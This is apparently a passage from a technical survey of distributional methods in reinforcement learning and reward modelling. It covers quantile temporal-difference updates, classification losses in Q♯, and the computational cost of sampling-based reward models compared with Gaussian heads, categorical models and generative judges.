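*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland and colleagues, 2023) finds that learning quantiles can improve estimates of a fixed policy's mean return from observed steps, even when the estimates are stored in a table. An ordinary update moves the estimate in proportion to its error, so with a step size of 0.1, one unexpected reward of 1,000 can move it by 100. A quantile update uses only whether the target is above or below the current quantile, so the same reward moves each quantile by less than 0.1.

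The average of the quantiles is therefore less sensitive to extreme rewards. But the algorithm may need many steps to correct an estimate that starts far from the correct value. The average of a few quantiles can also differ from the true mean, as in the earlier example of a rare return of −10.

Rowland and colleagues' result is consistent with the tabular equivalence, because quantile updates don't average the old and new means. These bounded updates help most when rewards are very noisy, whereas second-order regret bounds improve most when returns hardly vary. In both cases, the algorithm uses its data differently from one that simply averages returns. Learning a distribution cannot reduce the amount of data needed if the mean follows the ordinary update at every step.

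### Classification losses when only the mean matters

In Q♯'s mathematics experiments, the mean determined the whole distribution, but training with the likelihood loss gave slightly better validation scores than training with squared error. This is evidence that a classification loss can help value learning even when developers need only the mean.

One possible reason is that training with the log loss corrects confident mistakes much faster than training with squared error. Suppose a logistic output predicts success with probability 0.99, but the answer is wrong. The gradient with respect to the logistic function's input is 0.99 for the log loss and about 0.02 for squared error.

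The advantage does not appear in every task. Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model on finding a path through a star-shaped graph with d arms. Ordinary next-token training had taught the model to choose an arm at random, which is right 1/d of the time. Q♯ raised accuracy to nearly 100%, but so did controlled decoding, which learns the mean with squared error.

### What sampling adds to the cost of scoring

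The Diffusion Reward Model has to draw samples before it can output a score. Wang and colleagues raised DRM-Multi's score on RewardBench 2 from 56.5% to 65.6% by drawing 32 samples instead of one. Averaging 32 independent samples reduces the random error in the mean by a factor of about 5.7, so much of the improvement comes from reducing noise that the sampling introduced. A scalar model such as ArmoRM has no such noise and needs only one pass.

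The extra computation is small because the large backbone processes the text only once. Each sample then takes ten denoising steps with two predictions per step, so 32 samples need 640 runs of the small network. The table shows the estimated computation with an 8-billion-parameter backbone, 4,096 features and 1,000 input tokens. The estimates assume one multiplication per parameter per token, and 300 reasoning tokens for each verdict from a generative judge.

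| Source of the distribution | Multiplications after reading the text | Compared with reading the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian head | about 8,000 | negligible |
| Bayesian last layer | about 17 million | negligible |
| Diffusion head, 32 samples | about 8 billion | 0.1% |
| Generative judge, 32 verdicts | about 77 trillion | 10 times as much |

A Gaussian head needs the least computation because it calculates the mean and deviation directly. Repeated verdicts need by far the most, since the full language model has to produce every token of reasoning. Running the 32 judgements in parallel saves time but not computation. The diffusion head's ten steps must run in order, so scoring takes noticeably longer than you would expect from the operation count.

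Wang and colleagues describe sampling the reward as a way to scale computation that is unique to their model. A deterministic scalar model cannot do this, but generative judges can also be sampled repeatedly for verdicts. Voting over those verdicts brought only modest gains.

A categorical model produces its distribution without sampling. On the same hardware, the 32-billion-parameter OPRM scored a test set in 2.1 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes for a Bradley-Terry model, and their training times were similar. OPRM was faster because its standard output layer works with optimised software for running language models, so distributions are not necessarily faster to compute than scalars.

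The number of samples needed also depends on how developers use the distribution. Thirty-two may be enough for a stable mean, but they will include an outcome with a probability of 1% only about 28% of the time. A developer who wants the 0.01-quantile would need hundreds of samples. A Gaussian head can compute that quantile without sampling, but the result is accurate only if the distribution is close to Gaussian.
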